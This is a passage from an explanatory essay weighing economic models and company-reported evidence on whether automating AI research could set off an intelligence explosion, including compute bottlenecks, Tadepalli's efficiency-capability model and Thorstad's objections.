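Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, read the evidence more favorably. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the paper counts and assumed full automation with no shortage of compute or data. Under these assumptions, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so AI progress becomes ten times as fast after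 about 17 months.

That timetable depends on λ as well as r. The average λ in the calculation is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic, and suspect that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5 because researchers duplicate much of each other's work.

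### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Weighting compute by its share of the budget assumes that researchers can replace it to a moderate degree. The correction to r is too large if they can replace it easily, and too small if they can hardly replace it.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a company will use about 20% more compute per researcher when the elasticity is 2, and about 5% more when it is 0.5. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called substitutes, and those with an elasticity below 1 are called complements. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like the hot dogs and buns in Yudkowsky's example.

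Either result is plausible for AI research. A researcher with little compute can think harder about which experiments to run, or run smaller ones. But however much thought goes into an idea, somebody eventually has to test whether it works in a large model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the wages, headcount and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated raw compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that researchers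 and large experiments are close to perfect complements.

The same history can support both answers, depending on which price is used. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one good can replace another. But the largest models grew so fast that a single experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on compute as its price rose, so they probably can't replace it with researchers.

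The estimate for large experiments rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, so in their data the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the result could be badly wrong if the real ratio did change. Both estimates use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year.

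Whether an explosion is possible in their model depends largely on which of the two versions is used. If compute and labor are substitutes, r above 1 is enough. If they are complements, a fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which means proportional improvements get easier to find as software improves. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

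A ceiling can still be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula equivalent to an elasticity of 0.83, which implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. At that pace, a decade of progress would take four months, though the pace would slow once ideas became hard enough to find. If labor and compute start with equal weight, the same kind of formula gives a ceiling of only 2 when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 500 when it is 0.9. A small error in the elasticity can therefore change the ceiling enormously, and existing data can't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

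Better software might also raise the ceiling by making each experiment use less compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company applies the same savings to its largest training runs, so its experiments have to grow to match and the ceiling stays where it was. A company that only wanted to run models of a fixed ability with less compute would avoid this problem.

Another way around the limit is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict the behavior of a large model from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. A one-time improvement in these predictions would not change whether growth keeps accelerating, but continued improvement by AI researchers could. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed, partly because small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

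### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Simply counting researchers also means assuming that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is wrong for AI research. One example is Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. If the assumption were right, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than he does. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about chimpanzees and engineers.

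In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster, but people still have to do the rest. If people must do 10% of the work and nothing can replace those tasks, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, even if all the human researchers concentrate on them. If only capability improves, AI can take over more tasks from people, but the company has to spread the same computers across them, so the total amount of research labor hardly grows.

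Tadepalli estimated the returns on each by dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort, measured by the staff of AI companies, grew about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, averaged across several estimates, so its returns are just above 1.

Capability was harder to measure because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the range of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate how much more research AI can do as its horizon grows. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Tadepalli counts only about 46% of the growth in horizons, because the rest came from larger training runs.

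| | Main estimate of returns | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for each input.

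Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

This is also the input researchers disagree about most. One estimate, based on the price of running models that anyone can download, is that the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold a year. That would put efficiency returns at about 1.4. Another estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues, excludes every gain that depends on the size of the training run. This leaves a gain of only about 9% a year, which would put returns at about 0.1. The higher estimate is a closer match for this input because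 it concerns running AI systems rather than training them, but it comes from a small group of AI models over less than two years.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is also uncertain. The median in the simulations was 2.01, and the calculation assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Research tasks differ in more than length. For example, deciding which project to pursue may take an hour, but AI systems may remain bad at it long after they can do a week of programming.

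Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it does not address the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied. A severe shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even if both returns were well above 1. The model could also understate the chance of an explosion, because if AI became far better than people at judging which research is worth doing, the model would count that only as a gain in efficiency. It also assumes that humans keep some tasks at every stage, so it is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI took over research completely.

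### Data, difficult tasks and slow training runs

Full automation would add an enormous number of researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI agent uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a full workday, so OpenAI could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems and that OpenAI would stop using its computers to serve customers.

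Even if r were below 1, such a jump in numbers could cause a large temporary speed-up. But the jump is far outside the range in which economists have tested the research equation. Ho and Whitfill point out that, taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many Alec Radfords would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

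Training runs are the clearest example of such a wait, since they can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to shorten it. Developers can keep training an existing model instead of starting again, and they can use more efficient methods so that a new model reaches a given ability sooner. Nobody knows how much time these could save. A company that trains every model for three months can complete at most four rounds a year, however many researchers it has, though each round could bring a larger gain.

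A shortage of data could also slow progress. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem in mathematics and programming. It should also help in AI research, because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Biology is harder, since someone may have to grow cells or run a trial to test an idea. A software-driven explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research well before medicine.

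We know least about the tasks that AI finds hard. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarized in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In that model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion even though some tasks hold it back. But the model doesn't show which of these tasks will remain, or how much research depends on them.

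### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of their own research, which are a more direct test than data from before AI could do much of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that AI agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. In May, the agents' total was still below that of the human staff. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since records began in January 2025, though the company's compute had grown too.

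A day of agent time is worth much less than a day of a researcher's. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity, because compute and the tasks hardest to automate will limit it.

Success on harder tasks is rising quickly, though unevenly. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. The argument about bottlenecks predicts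 large differences like this. If a project needs both kinds of work, people still have to do most of the complex coding.

Measures of how fast models improve address the question more directly. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the new model's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

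A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (reported by The News International, November 29). Both statements could be true if AI had begun to help only recently, or if it let the lab release models more often without making each one much better. But the October finding is based on a measured trend, so it deserves more weight than his remark.

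The evidence from Anthropic is more favorable to acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of the company. METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. It found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

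This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research, but it is weaker evidence that the acceleration will sustain itself. If nostalgebraist is right that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic's doubling may have had little to do with AI assistance. Even if AI assistance did cause it, a useful new tool can double the pace of research once without setting off further doublings. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep accelerating without faster growth in staff or compute, and one doubling over about a year is too little to show that. Chan and colleagues think that the gains from AI assistance have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

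Naam is more skeptical, because the gap he found between METR's horizons and those on companies' real research has been widening. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Tadepalli's model uses the growth of METR's horizons to estimate capability, so slower growth on real research would lower its estimate of returns. But his main estimate of capability returns is 3.45, so horizons on real research would have to grow about three and a half times more slowly than he assumed to bring the returns down to 1. The widening gap is a reason for doubt, but four months of data are not enough to settle the question.

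### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He asks which quantity is supposed to grow. He also argues that the claim requires growth to accelerate for a long time, an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

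Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed for chips and many other things. A process with many parts is held back by the parts that are hardest to improve. Hardware runs into physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as Thompson and colleagues found in chess and weather forecasting. He concludes that the best-known philosophical defenses of the hypothesis, including the one by Chalmers, do not overcome these reasons.

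The models of AI research include the difficulty of finding ideas in β, and progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh it. Better products did not create more researchers in the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied, but better AI does if AI does the research. This partly answers Thorstad's point, which rules out an explosion only if r is below 1. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

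Tadepalli's model shows that tasks only humans can do need not stop an explosion if their number shrinks quickly enough. The two METR researchers who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considered shortages of data, training compute and experiments as bottlenecks. They think any of these could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". This is a much weaker claim than saying such an acceleration is likely, and it is not enough for someone who shares Thorstad's view of the burden of proof.

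The argument from steady gains in performance is harder to assess because, as the chess ratings show, it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill point out that r usually measures software's efficiency, not its intelligence. Intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, so measuring it directly could lower r. But a small gain in intelligence might make a researcher much more productive, which would raise r. They found almost no data on how intelligence affects research productivity.

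Physical limits are the least disputed part of Thorstad's case, since Chan and colleagues also accept that r must eventually fall below 1. But they define an intelligence explosion as years' worth of progress within months. That could happen well before AI reached any physical limit, and without AI becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. So Thorstad could be right about the hypothesis he attacks even if AI research sped up tenfold for a year or two.
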